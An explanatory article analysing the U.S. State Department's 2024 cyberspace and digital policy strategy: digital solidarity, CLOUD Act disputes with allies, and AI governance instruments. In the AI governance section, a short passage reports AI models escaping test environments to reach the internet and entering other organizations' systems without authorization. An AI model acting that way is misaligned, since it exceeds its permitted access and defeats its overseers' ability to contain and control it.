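# The U.S. State Department's International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy of 2024

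## Where the strategy came from and how it is organized

The U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* is a plan for American diplomacy on computer networks, digital technology and artificial intelligence. Secretary of State Antony Blinken released it on 6 May 2024. The department wrote it with other federal agencies, and its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, then two years old, led the work. The plan is based on what the department calls digital solidarity, meaning a willingness to work together on shared goals, help partners build capacity and provide mutual support. It applies that idea through three guiding principles, four action areas and 23 narrower "lines of effort", which the department meant to prioritize for three to five years.

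Blinken announced the strategy at the RSA Conference, an annual cybersecurity meeting in San Francisco. In his *2024 RSA Conference Address*, Blinken (2024) called digital solidarity the strategy's "North Star" and sorted American technology diplomacy into five kinds of work: building agreement that technology should serve development and human rights, shaping rules and norms, helping trusted companies compete abroad, making supply chains more resilient, and keeping the most sensitive technologies away from rivals. Nathaniel Fick, who headed the cyber bureau, took questions from reporters afterwards. In InformationWeek's *Questions for the Bureau for Cyberspace and Digital Policy*, Fick says technology belongs in every part of foreign policy because economic output and military strength increasingly depend on the ability to innovate in key technologies.

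Blinken's speech covered more ground than the strategy. He talked about biotechnology, critical minerals and limits on the export of advanced chips. None of these has its own line of effort in the strategy, which does not include the chip controls.

### Earlier strategies and the cyber bureau

The White House published the first American strategy of this kind, the *International Strategy for Cyberspace* (2011), in May 2011. Howard Schmidt, then President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, presented it as the country's first comprehensive one in *Launching the U.S. International Strategy for Cyberspace* (2011). The strategy's goal was an "open, interoperable, secure, and reliable" infrastructure, where "interoperable" means that networks and devices anywhere can work with one another. The 2024 strategy kept all four adjectives.

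The 2024 strategy also keeps much else from the Obama administration's policy. Both call for norms of state behavior, meaning shared expectations about what governments may do in cyberspace. Both also back the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, offer training to poorer countries, and warn that a cyberattack could trigger commitments under military alliances. The setting had changed more than the policy. Almost a third of the world's people used the internet in 2011, and about two-thirds did by 2024.

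The State Department issued the *Department of State International Cyberspace Policy Strategy* in 2016, between the 2011 and 2024 strategies, as Congress had required in a spending law. It is largely a progress report on the 2011 goals. In its 2024 announcement, which appears in HSToday's *Building Digital Solidarity*, the department described the new strategy as an update of the 2011 strategy rather than the 2016 one.

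The department took longer to decide who should do the work. Love-Grayer (2025) traced the steps in *Cyber Diplomacy*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. From 2011 a coordinator for cyber issues worked out of the secretary's office. In January 2019 members of Congress proposed a single office for cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom. That June the department told Congress it intended to create a bureau for security matters only. GAO found in 2020 that the department had not involved the other agencies concerned, and in 2021 that it had not shown the data and evidence behind its proposal. The department then consulted those agencies, reviewed its staffing and skills, and adopted the broader design. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress had set up, had also recommended a bureau, according to Politico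 Pro's *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy*.

The cyber bureau opened in April 2022 with three policy units, for cyberspace security, communications policy and digital freedom. The department's opening announcement, carried by HSToday, put a career diplomat, Jennifer Bachus, in charge until the Senate confirmed an ambassador. Fick became the first to hold that post. Congress also wrote the bureau into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, its head is the department's principal cyberspace official and reports to the deputy secretary. The secretary can have the head report instead to an under secretary, who ranks below the deputy, but only after consulting two congressional committees and sending them a justification. The reporting line matters because the offices for security, economics and human rights, which all handle some cyber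 issues, answer to different under secretaries, and a bureau under any one of them might have trouble directing the offices under the others.

The cyber bureau was small for the range of issues it covered, with an allocation of about $24 million and 108 positions in each of the fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to Love-Grayer. In January 2023, Blinken added a separate office for critical and emerging technology, which reported directly to the secretary and led on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Officials in the cyber bureau told GAO that the two offices overlapped on AI policy. The next administration later broke up the bureau.

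The 2024 strategy also carries out parts of two broader ones. The National Security Strategy of October 2022 set the general aim of a "free, open, secure, and prosperous world". The National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 called for shifting responsibility for defense toward the governments and companies best placed to reduce risk, and for changing incentives to favor long-term investment in security. It also called for international partnerships, which became the State Department's task.

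Congress had also required the strategy. A law of 23 December 2022 called for an international cyberspace strategy within a year, and the department published it more than four months late. The public text clearly includes several of the items listed in the U.S. Code, such as an account of foreign threats, a review of rival ideas about norms, and plans for cyber issues in mutual defense agreements. It lacks the required assessments of whether American policy tools had deterred attackers, whether the department had enough money, staff and legal authority, and whether its organization suited the job. Some of this may be in a classified annex, which the law permits, but the public strategy sets goals without giving their costs. Congress also required an update within a year of each new president's inauguration, which made the next one due in January 2026.

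### The problems it was meant to meet

The U.S. State Department began its threat assessment with China, which it called "the broadest, most active, and most persistent cyber threat" to American networks. Its main concern was pre-positioning, in which Chinese operators try to break into critical infrastructure in peacetime so that they can disrupt it in a conflict. Their aim would be either to keep the United States from sending forces to Asia or to cause enough chaos at home to affect American decisions in a crisis. The department believed China could already disrupt pipelines and railways.

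Russia used cyberattacks in its invasion of Ukraine, and the damage spread to civilian infrastructure elsewhere in Europe. It also shelters ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. North Korea steals cryptocurrency and sends thousands of IT workers abroad, and the proceeds help pay for its weapons programs. The department calls Iran's approach opportunistic. Iranian operators attacked control devices in the water sector and, after the Hamas attack of October 2023, ran campaigns to wipe data and leak stolen files.

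The department cites no sources for its account of the four governments. It does cite a chart by the data company Statista for the claim that cybercrime will cost the world more than $23 trillion in 2027. That figure is hard to believe, since China's entire economy produced less than that in 2023.

The department is also concerned about who makes the internet's rules. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments have long made them together, an arrangement known as the multistakeholder model. The department accuses Russia and China of promoting a system in which states decide from the top down, and of using UN bodies to win over developing countries. It also accuses authoritarian governments, China above all, of trying to redefine "democracy" and "human rights" in UN texts. The department says a growing number of governments, including some "backsliding democracies", misuse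 spyware and facial recognition against journalists and activists.

Some 2.6 billion people, a third of the world, had no internet access, and 80 percent of women in low-income countries did not use the internet. The department treats this as a strategic problem as much as a development problem, because governments that want networks quickly and cheaply may turn to Chinese suppliers. Beijing distorts the market to favor these suppliers, and in the American view their products compromise the customer's security. The department also believes that Chinese firms export surveillance methods along with the equipment. Much of the strategy aims to make these countries a competing offer.

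### Principles, action areas and lines of effort

Three principles apply throughout the strategy. The department will offer a positive program grounded in international law and human rights, rather than only oppose rivals. It will pursue security, development and innovation together, reasoning that a country cannot build a useful digital economy on networks it has not secured. And it will use every suitable diplomatic tool across the whole "digital ecosystem", which includes undersea cables, satellites, data centers, software, technical standards and AI.

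The action areas run from building and governing digital systems to defending them and helping others do the same.

| Action area | Lines of effort | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An open, inclusive, secure and resilient digital ecosystem | 5 | Telecommunications networks; cloud services and data centers; undersea cables; satellites; the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications |
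| 2. Rights-respecting digital and data governance, in line with partners | 7 | Data flows; principles for AI and other emerging technologies; technical standards; civil society participation; a shared vision of digital rights; a UN cybercrime treaty; defense against information manipulation |
| 3. Responsible state behavior and defense against threats | 8 | Norms at the UN; disruption of hostile state activity; help for partners under attack; penalties for offending states; mutual defense treaties; ransomware; elections; commercial spyware |
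| 4. Partners' digital and cyber capacity | 3 | Help with laws and regulation; cyber training and technical aid; faster ways to deliver assistance |

"Rights-respecting" is the department's term for technology and rules consistent with international human rights law. The 23 lines vary in scope, so counting them is a poor way to judge where the department put its effort. One covers only the negotiation of a cybercrime treaty, which the UN adopted before the end of 2024, while another covers all of AI governance along with other emerging technologies.

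The strategy's horizon of three to five years extended to between 2027 and 2029, but Blinken had a little over eight months left in office when it was released.

### The four signposts

The department expected "progress, pauses, and reversals", and it thought the work would outlast the strategy. In the conclusion it named four early "signposts" by which to tell whether the United States and its partners were moving forward. In plain words:

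1. The United States and its partners agree on guiding principles for responsible AI, and invest significantly in the knowledge and equipment needed to test advanced systems, including through the launch of a U.S. AI Safety Institute. They also advance global norms for the use of AI.
2. They work out shared principles for the security of undersea cables, cloud services and data centers, and do more to help emerging economies get access to the cloud.
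3. They steer UN talks on security in cyberspace toward practical questions: how states can carry out the norms they have already endorsed, and how every state can become able to handle cyber threats.
4. The State Department draws on a new cyber aid fund, the Cyberspace, Digital Connectivity, and Related Technologies Fund, to send help quickly after an attack and to build lasting defenses. Host countries then invest more of their own money.

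The department attached no figure or date to any of these signposts. Parts of two were already in place when the strategy was published. The AI Safety Institute had signed an agreement with its British counterpart, and Congress had created the aid fund and put money into it. The UN signpost is easy to meet, since talks can become more practical without any government behaving better. The fourth is the closest to being testable, because an outsider could in principle check payments, response times and host countries' spending. In April 2025 Love-Grayer told Congress that GAO had not assessed progress toward the strategy's goals and that it was too early to say whether the bureau's efforts were producing measurable results in the four action areas.

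### What kind of document it is

The strategy directs diplomacy but does not create law or appropriate money, which only Congress can do. The new funds that the U.S. State Department cites come from acts of Congress. The CHIPS and Science Act supplied $500 million for secure chip supply chains and telecommunications networks, and two other acts created and financed the cyber aid fund. The department could only promise to work with Congress on any additional legal powers.

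Many of the programs in the strategy were already under way, and the phrase "will continue" recurs throughout. A coalition of nearly 60 countries against ransomware was already meeting, and a program to warn governments and companies in East Asia and the Pacific about untrusted suppliers of undersea cables had run since 2021. Much of the document can fairly be called a catalogue, but it was probably useful inside Washington. The programs belonged to many agencies, and gathering them under one purpose strengthened the department's claim to lead and coordinate them. Love-Grayer reports that the cyber bureau was still trying to clarify the department's role among other agencies at the time.

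The department also conceded that its influence abroad depends partly on what the United States does at home, where diplomats have little say. For example, the 2023 cybersecurity strategy supports legislation to limit the collection of personal data, but only Congress can pass it. Because the department's strategy lacks legal force, a later secretary of state could drop most of its 23 lines of effort without a vote in Congress, although the bureau and the aid fund exist by statute.

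## Digital solidarity and its argument with digital sovereignty

Few governments would object to the State Department's definition of digital solidarity. The department then made a contested claim, that countries that use technology in a rights-respecting way become "more secure, resilient, self-determining, and prosperous" by working together. Self-determination is also the aim of digital sovereignty, the view that a state should control the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on. The department was offering other governments a different way to gain the self-determination many of them already wanted.

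### From cloud rules to foreign policy

In a footnote, the department credits the idea of digital solidarity to Pablo Chavez, a former senior aide in the U.S. Senate who had also worked in public policy at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. In *Toward Digital Solidarity*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Chavez (2022) described an "alternative path to achieving technological self-determination" through alliances among open, democratic and rules-based societies. Governments had just learned from the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine how much they relied on others for vaccines, microchips and energy. Many turned to digital sovereignty, which Chavez thought was closer to a slogan than a policy. It drove industrial policy and regulation in the EU, India, Australia and Canada, while China and Russia used it to justify barriers between their domestic internet and the rest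 of the world.

Most of the article is about cloud computing, the storage, processing power and software that customers rent from data center operators. Chavez wanted democracies to agree on common cloud rules. Under his proposal, Europeans would relax their ownership and location rules, and the United States would accept limits on its investigators.

The department made the idea much broader by adding development aid, support for human rights and help after cyberattacks, such as those on Ukraine, Costa Rica and Albania. It also gave emerging economies a central place and loosened the membership test. In the preface, Blinken offers to work with any country or actor committed to technology that is open, safe and secure and that fosters democratic societies. This version offered poorer countries more than Chavez's did, but it offered Europeans less because it dropped most of the American concessions.

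### The argument, step by step

Chavez and the department reason roughly as follows:

1. Governments have good reason to want control over the technology they depend on.
2. Closing markets to foreign suppliers is an expensive way to get it, and it can weaken security.
3. Shared rules and a choice among trusted suppliers can provide self-determination without closing the market.

The wish for control is the easiest part of digital sovereignty to defend, since the United States acts on it too. Chavez points out that the Defense Department and the agency that buys for much of the federal government sometimes restrict where contractors may store sensitive data, much as France does. In *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a report for the think tank New America, Fang and Hwang (2024) add that the law threatening to ban TikTok showed that Washington would give up its old commitment to an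 open internet for security and protectionism.

The claim that closure is costly is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Chavez argues that separate data centers and special partnerships raise costs, and that European software companies grow faster on American infrastructure. He cites a forecast by the accounting firm KPMG that the European cloud market will be worth 560 billion euros by 2030, about half of it in software, but this doesn't measure how much of that value restrictions would destroy. He also lists TikTok among the companies that started on rented infrastructure and later built their own. TikTok is an awkward example because its parent company grew up in China, one of the most closed internet markets in the world. Fang and Hwang observe that political control at home has not kept China from innovating or competing abroad. Closure clearly doesn't always fail, though France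 may be too small to repeat China's success, and perhaps the EU is too.

The department's best example on security is Ukraine, which moved government data to the cloud while Russian forces were destroying the buildings that held it. This is a strong argument against keeping all data in one country, but a much weaker one against requiring data to stay somewhere in the EU.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because it depends on having several trusted suppliers to choose from. In mobile networks, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea can all meet the department's test, which is that a supplier should operate mainly in countries with independent courts and be free of control by an authoritarian government. The department also funds trials of Open RAN, a network design that lets operators mix equipment from different makers. The argument is weakest in cloud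 computing, the industry for which Chavez devised it. Chavez names three American companies with a full range of services (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and describes their European competitors as significantly smaller. A government that switches from Microsoft to Google is still exposed to the same American laws.

### French government cloud contracts

In May 2021 three French ministers announced a "Trusted Cloud" label for companies serving the public sector and vital industries such as energy and health care. To qualify, a provider needed SecNumCloud, a demanding security certificate from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and had to keep its servers in France. The company selling the service also had to be European and European-owned.

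The French government still allowed American technology. It approved a plan for the French companies Capgemini and Orange to own a new firm, Bleu, which would license Microsoft's cloud software and run it with staff in France. Google made a similar arrangement with the defense and electronics company Thales, which would hold the majority stake and manage the encryption keys. French competitors and President Macron's rivals across the political spectrum had wanted something stricter. ANSSI then tightened SecNumCloud, requiring customer and technical data to stay in the EU and limiting shareholders from outside the EU to 39 percent of a provider. The U.S. government's 2026 report on foreign trade barriers describes the ownership rule as a requirement for 61 percent EU ownership (Geist, 2026).

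The ownership rule makes sense given the CLOUD Act. Since March 2018 the act has required providers under U.S. jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, even when they hold it abroad. Storing data in Paris therefore gives no protection if an American company runs the servers. An ownership rule might keep the data out of the act's reach, which a location rule alone cannot do.

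American officials replied that investigators had this power before 2018. The act also contains safeguards, which *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes. A provider can ask a court to change or cancel certain orders that might break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The court then weighs both governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way. A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the act, and the EU had none when the department published its strategy. The EU's highest court had also ruled in 2020, in Schrems II, that American surveillance law did not adequately protect Europeans' data.

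European policymakers also feared losing cloud service altogether. Chavez reports that they often discussed whether American sanctions on a third country could cut a European bank off from its cloud provider. Russia's expulsion from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages, made the scenario easier to imagine.

Chavez proposed a remedy for each worry. The United States and the EU would sign a CLOUD Act agreement with real limits on access. American investigators seeking data from a European agency or a large, well-known company would go directly to that organization rather than to its cloud provider. He recommended candid talks and portability to address the fear of a cut-off, with common technical standards that let customers move their data and software to another provider. France would accept servers in any country that had adopted the partners' security and privacy standards,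 and SecNumCloud would develop into a single European certificate consistent with those standards.

These remedies would have helped, but probably not enough for the most sensitive data. An agreement would have narrowed American access without ending it. If customers hold their own encryption keys, the provider has little readable data to surrender, but it can still stop the service. Portability helps only customers who have some warning and somewhere else to go. Agreements have also been slow to arrive. In 2022 Chavez expected one with Canada soon, but the two countries were still negotiating when Senator Ron Wyden wrote to urge changes to the American position. He was responding to Bill C-22, a Canadian surveillance bill that was before Canada's Senate in November 2026.

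In the 2024 strategy, the department kept the part about agreements and promised to help negotiate more. It also backed two arrangements for moving personal data across borders. These are the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which the two sides negotiated after the Schrems II ruling, and the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, whose members certify companies' privacy practices so that data can pass between countries with different laws. But the strategy's passages on cloud services and data flows did not address portability or the fear of a cut-off, and they proposed no new limits on American investigators.

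It was more definite about what it wanted other governments to stop doing. The department said it would keep arguing against three measures:

- data localization, or rules that keep data inside a country;
- network usage fees, which telecom operators would charge companies that send them heavy traffic;
- digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large online businesses.

The department argues that these measures give a perception of control and often undermine growth and security, but it offers no figures to support this. The three measures have little in common technically, but large American companies would bear much of the cost of each.

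### Whom the idea opposes

Adam Segal, an adviser at the department, presented digital solidarity as a counter to authoritarian states. This fits much of the strategy, but the department also warns that "some of our close partners and allies" have embraced a "growing digital sovereignty narrative", and that this could damage its aims for the digital economy and cybersecurity.

Chavez had already distinguished the French policy from the Chinese and Russian ones. But he also found the French demand for a local partner "loosely similar" to Chinese rules on joint ventures, and he worried that France's example would encourage other countries to divide up the internet. The mechanisms are comparable, but their purposes are very different. France was setting conditions for suppliers to public bodies and vital industries, while China decides which foreign websites its citizens can see. Because the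 department used one phrase for both, an ally could reasonably wonder whether digital solidarity included it or was directed against it.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that digital solidarity mainly serves American companies. Fang and Hwang make a similar charge against the "freedom to connect" that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton promoted in 2010, which they say tied global free speech to market access for Silicon Valley. Chavez, who had worked for two of the three leading American cloud providers, openly acknowledges the commercial interest, writing that sales in Europe support the providers' research, their American jobs and the U.S. tax base. The department values the early warnings that companies and trade associations give it about foreign rules that target American firms.

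Digital solidarity can be a sound idea even if it serves American interests. European software businesses also profit from cheap, advanced infrastructure, and the department acknowledged that the United States should lead in holding technology platforms accountable. But a fair bargain needs concessions from both sides, and the strategy is much clearer about what allies should give up than about what the United States would concede.

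Fang and Hwang argue that digital solidarity abandons the hope of a global internet and accepts a "balkanized" world in which the non-autocracies maintain their own technology. They also think it depends on "risky and unsubstantiated assumptions", much as the internet optimism of the Clinton years did. They want the United States to compete with China over fewer technologies, judge conduct by values rather than by who is acting, and stay open to working with Beijing on technical standards.

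Their New America colleague Akash Kapur heard something closer to the opposite in Blinken's announcement. Kapur (2024) examined the speech for *Foreign Policy* in *What Is Digital Solidarity, and Why Does the U.S. Want It?* Fang and Hwang quote Kapur's remark that the speech was "replete with references to openness, globalization, and a more democratic world", with an optimism that recalled the internet's early promise. Both readings have some support, because the rhetoric is open to everyone while the supplier test divides the market.

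The department could reply that the test concerns courts and government control and excludes no country by name. In practice, the test rules out the main Chinese suppliers, which are often cheaper. The department notes that many of the states looking for cheap networks also want to keep their "autonomy and neutrality". Such a government loses some of its freedom of choice unless American aid covers the price difference.

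The objection about dependence is harder to answer, because a country that keeps its market open and buys American technology has to trust that the United States will keep supplying it. When the department wrote the strategy, the risk that the United States would cut off its allies was still mostly hypothetical.

### Dependence in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, used export controls to bar non-U.S. residents from Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models from the American AI company Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026), Anthropic responded by suspending access worldwide. The administration lifted the ban later that month, and the models returned on 1 July.

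Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States held a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Aura Salla, also a member, from the Parliament's largest political group, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could cut off overnight. Technology executives in Asia promoted their own products as alternatives.

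Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered in a 16 July cable to American diplomats that there was "no government 'magic button'", and that pausing narrow uses or requiring 30 days of testing before a release did not amount to a kill switch. In an order of 2 June, President Trump had asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for such tests. Rubio did not mention Anthropic or the ban in the cable.

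Rubio was right in a narrow sense, since the June episode involved no hidden device. The government gave a legal order and a company complied. But the result for a customer abroad was the same as if there had been such a device, and the fear that Chavez had reported in 2022 was about legal orders. This is only one case, it lasted less than three weeks, and there was a serious reason for the order, because the models can greatly assist complex hacking operations. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sympathized with the safety concern, but told Reuters that Washington's habit of using tariffs and sanctions against friends made it hard to win support for the department's message. Europeans feared that the United States might later use their reliance on its AI as an economic weapon. An agreed rule on notice, or an exemption for allies, would have helped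 a great deal in June.

In the July cable, Rubio also told diplomats to describe efforts to build rival AI systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources, and to say that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure for other countries: "They build it. It's yours." He was using the appeal of sovereignty to sell American products. But owning the data center does not protect a customer against an order that covers the model running inside it.

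Much of the policy itself dates from 2024. CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an earlier cable that Rubio sent on 18 February. He opposed data localization, warned that China was attaching restrictive data policies to attractive infrastructure projects, and told diplomats to promote the privacy rules forum that the 2024 strategy had backed. The July cable added an instruction to resist network usage fees, which the strategy had also opposed.

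The treatment of allies changed much more. In 2024 the department took credit for helping to negotiate a framework that let data flow under the EU's privacy law. In February 2026 Rubio cited that law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as an example of "unnecessarily burdensome" restrictions. The July cable also classed local content moderation rules as a form of digital sovereignty to oppose. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of the board that oversees Dutch intelligence services, told Reuters that the previous administration had "attempted to woo European customers", while the current one was demanding that Europeans disregard their own privacy rules.

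In another cable, dated 23 November 2026, Rubio complained about France's SecNumCloud certification, debates in Malaysia, and a proposed EU law on cloud and AI. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), it was at least his fourth directive in a year defending American technology companies against foreign regulation. He told diplomats to raise the matter with their counterparts by 19 December. They were to say that the CLOUD Act provides for Justice Department oversight and judicial review, that many other countries have similar powers, and that the Act should not be equated with Chinese law, under which companies must hand over data without due process or appeal.

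These are reasonable points about how the act works, but they do not address the French objection that American law applies to the data at all. In 2024 the department defended the act and promised to negotiate agreements under it, but the talking points that The News International lists include no such promise.

Geist sees a two-part American strategy of claiming access to data anywhere through the CLOUD Act and using trade policy to pressure countries that try to move their data out of reach. The 2026 trade barriers report singles out five countries for their rules on government cloud purchases, and all five entries are new or much longer than the year before. The Canadian entry concerns a proposal to keep government cloud data in Canada, with providers that foreign laws cannot compel without Canada's consent. Canada still wanted digital sovereignty even though it was a founding member of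 the privacy rules forum, one of the institutions of digital solidarity.

The EU law that Rubio criticized is a proposal the European Commission made on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic's models. According to EconoTimes, it would set sovereignty criteria for cloud services across the EU and give public authorities ways to depend less on foreign providers. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, says the proposal is meant to keep most of the market open to "like-minded partners" and hopes it will be adopted in the last quarter of 2027. The proposal is fairly close to the common European standard that Chavez wanted, except that the EU would decide which partners count as like-minded.

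## How the strategy handles AI governance and trustworthy AI

The State Department put AI in the same line of effort as other emerging technologies but considered it especially urgent. It thought the AI revolution might move faster than the spread of the internet had, and it warned that governments would not have "the luxury of time" they had had on other digital issues. UN members had taken almost 25 years to agree on their current framework for state behavior in cyberspace, whose norms are voluntary.

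The need for speed is a good reason to start with voluntary agreements, which a few governments and companies can conclude in months, but a weaker reason to keep them voluntary. The State Department said little about what should come next.

### Benefits and risks

The department's hopes for AI were largely about development, including food security, health care, disaster preparedness and better government. It wanted emerging economies to help build the technology as well as use it, partly to reduce the risk that AI would add to global instability.

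The State Department warns that AI might worsen inequality, stifle competition, aggravate discrimination, invade privacy, strengthen cyberattacks and help authoritarian governments watch and repress their citizens. It also mentions copyright, changes in employment, new military uses and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a system learns from. The energy that advanced chips and data centers need could also keep poorer countries from building their own AI.

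The strategy devotes the most space to disinformation, including a whole line of effort on information manipulation. It discusses surveillance and cyber misuse throughout but mentions bias only briefly.

Nearly all of these harms come from people misusing AI or from its effects on markets and societies. The department does not discuss loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The closest topic it covers is a plan to work with the Department of Homeland Security on disruptions that building AI into critical infrastructure might cause.

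Loss of control over AI was already a well-known concern in May 2024. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which the department cites with approval, warned that advanced AI might behave in ways its developers did not intend. President Biden's executive order on AI named evasion of human control through deception as one danger of the most powerful models. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asked developers to pay attention to models that copy themselves or train other models. The strategy reprints the code's 11 headings but omits the list of risks beneath them.

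The strategy's omission of loss of control is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. At the time, surveillance and jobs were more immediate concerns for many of the countries the department wanted to persuade, and the evidence for loss of control was still mostly theoretical. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has since disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed tests in which their models also reached beyond the test environment. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they don't clearly fit any of the risks on the department's list.

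### What "trustworthy" means

The department usually describes good AI as "safe, secure, and trustworthy" but never defines "trustworthy". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, had already defined trustworthy AI by seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The department planned to promote NIST's work abroad.

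| NIST characteristic | Meaning | Treatment in the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job accurately and consistently | Only indirectly, through support for testing and verification |
| Safe | It does not endanger people, property or the environment | Frequent, but with no standard for how safe is safe enough |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and recovers from them | Data poisoning; security controls in the G7 code |
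| Accountable and transparent | People can learn about the system and know who answers for it | Public reporting in the G7 code; the Bletchley Declaration |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it produces a result and what the result means | Absent |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects personal information | A listed risk; data protection in the G7 code |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers look for discrimination and reduce it | A listed risk |

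The department does not name simple error among the risks of AI. This gap, shown in the first row, matters most because NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics. A medical system that keeps patients' data private and treats every group alike is still useless if its diagnoses are wrong.

The department also applies "trustworthy" to vendors, cloud services and data centers. For mobile networks, whether it trusts a supplier depends on the courts and government in the supplier's country. NIST's seven characteristics describe the AI system itself, wherever it comes from, so a Chinese model could in principle meet them all. A government that followed the department's advice to choose trustworthy AI would not know whether to test the product or investigate the supplier.

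Leaving "trustworthy" undefined probably made it easier for governments with different laws to endorse trustworthy AI, but it also meant they could do so without agreeing on which systems qualified.

### From company promises to a G7 code

The department started with companies and then sought broader international support. In July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies to develop the technology safely and openly. Eight more companies, one of them based abroad, joined in September. The G7 group of large advanced democracies, led by Japan, then expanded the commitments into an international code. It released the code on 30 October 2023, the same day Biden issued his executive order, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. American diplomats then tried to persuade countries and companies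 outside the G7 to accept the code.

Inflection, one of the original seven companies, supported the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* because the code built on the July commitments and made them operate globally. Companies that sell in many countries have an obvious interest in similar rules everywhere.

The code's 11 actions fall into five groups:

- Developers should test their systems and reduce the risks they find, watch for misuse and weaknesses after release, and invest in safety research (actions 1, 2 and 8).
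- They should publish each system's abilities and limits, share information about incidents, and disclose how they manage risk (actions 3, 4 and 5).
- They should protect their systems from intruders and disloyal staff, and safeguard personal data and intellectual property (actions 6 and 11).
- They should help users recognize AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, and support international technical standards (actions 7 and 10).
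- They should give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9).

In the first and most detailed action, the G7 wants both developers and independent outsiders to test AI systems at several points, particularly before release. The dangers to look for include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and events that could set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city.

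None of the actions is legally binding. The G7 calls the code "voluntary guidance" and lets each jurisdiction apply it in its own way. Many actions carry qualifiers such as "where technically feasible". In the strongest passage, the G7 tells developers not to build or release systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights, but it sets no penalty for doing so. The binding obligations mentioned in the code, such as states' duties under human rights law, already existed.

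The G7 intended the code as a stopgap while governments developed more lasting rules. In a separate statement, the G7 (2023) promised to review and update the code, which also includes a commitment to propose ways of monitoring whether companies follow it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting system to do this in February 2025. The system has made companies' practices easier to compare, but participation is voluntary and companies report on themselves.

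Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the wider framework around the code as the first AI policy package of its kind from the G7's democratic leaders, and a promising sign of alignment. The G7 governments reached agreement quickly, but they already agreed on a great deal. The department's plan to go beyond the G7 was more ambitious. Japan helped in May 2024 by starting a "Friends Group" of nearly 50 supporting governments, but members did not have to pass new laws.

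### The other instruments

The department relied on several other agreements and projects, most of which also lacked legal force.

| Instrument | Purpose | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the United States and China, encourage transparency and accountability from developers of the most advanced AI | Political statement |
| U.S.-UK memorandum (April 2024) | The two countries' AI safety institutes work on the science of measuring and testing AI risks | Voluntary cooperation |
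| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Federal agencies develop safety standards and protect privacy and civil rights; the State Department strengthens American leadership abroad | Binding on agencies, with some duties for companies |
| AI in Global Development Playbook | Advice on using AI in poorer countries and managing its risks | Guidance |
| Synthetic-content task force | Agencies share information about detecting and labeling AI-generated content | Coordination |
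| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Principles and best practices for every military use of AI | Not legally binding |

The executive order was the important exception because it required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. The State Department wrote that the order had strengthened the American position in international talks. But a president can cancel an executive order without Congress, so that advantage depended on who won the next election.

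The task force was also meant to seek global commitments to label authentic government material. This is a sensible addition to detection because forgers have no reason to label their videos as fake, and a government's mark on its genuine videos gives the public something to check.

The Political Declaration is broader than the UN talks in Geneva, which concern autonomous weapons. Armed forces also use AI to analyze intelligence, plan supplies and advise commanders, and the department called the declaration the first attempt to set principles for all military uses of AI. The department continued to support the Geneva talks.

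### What the department delivered in 2024

The department released two AI documents and launched a partnership before the change of administration. In July 2024 it published a Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights, which connects NIST's framework to international human rights law. The profile gave organizations a more practical account of rights-respecting AI than the strategy had. In September the department and eight American technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with $100 million in commitments to promote responsible AI for sustainable development. The department and USAID, the American development agency, also released the playbook that month.

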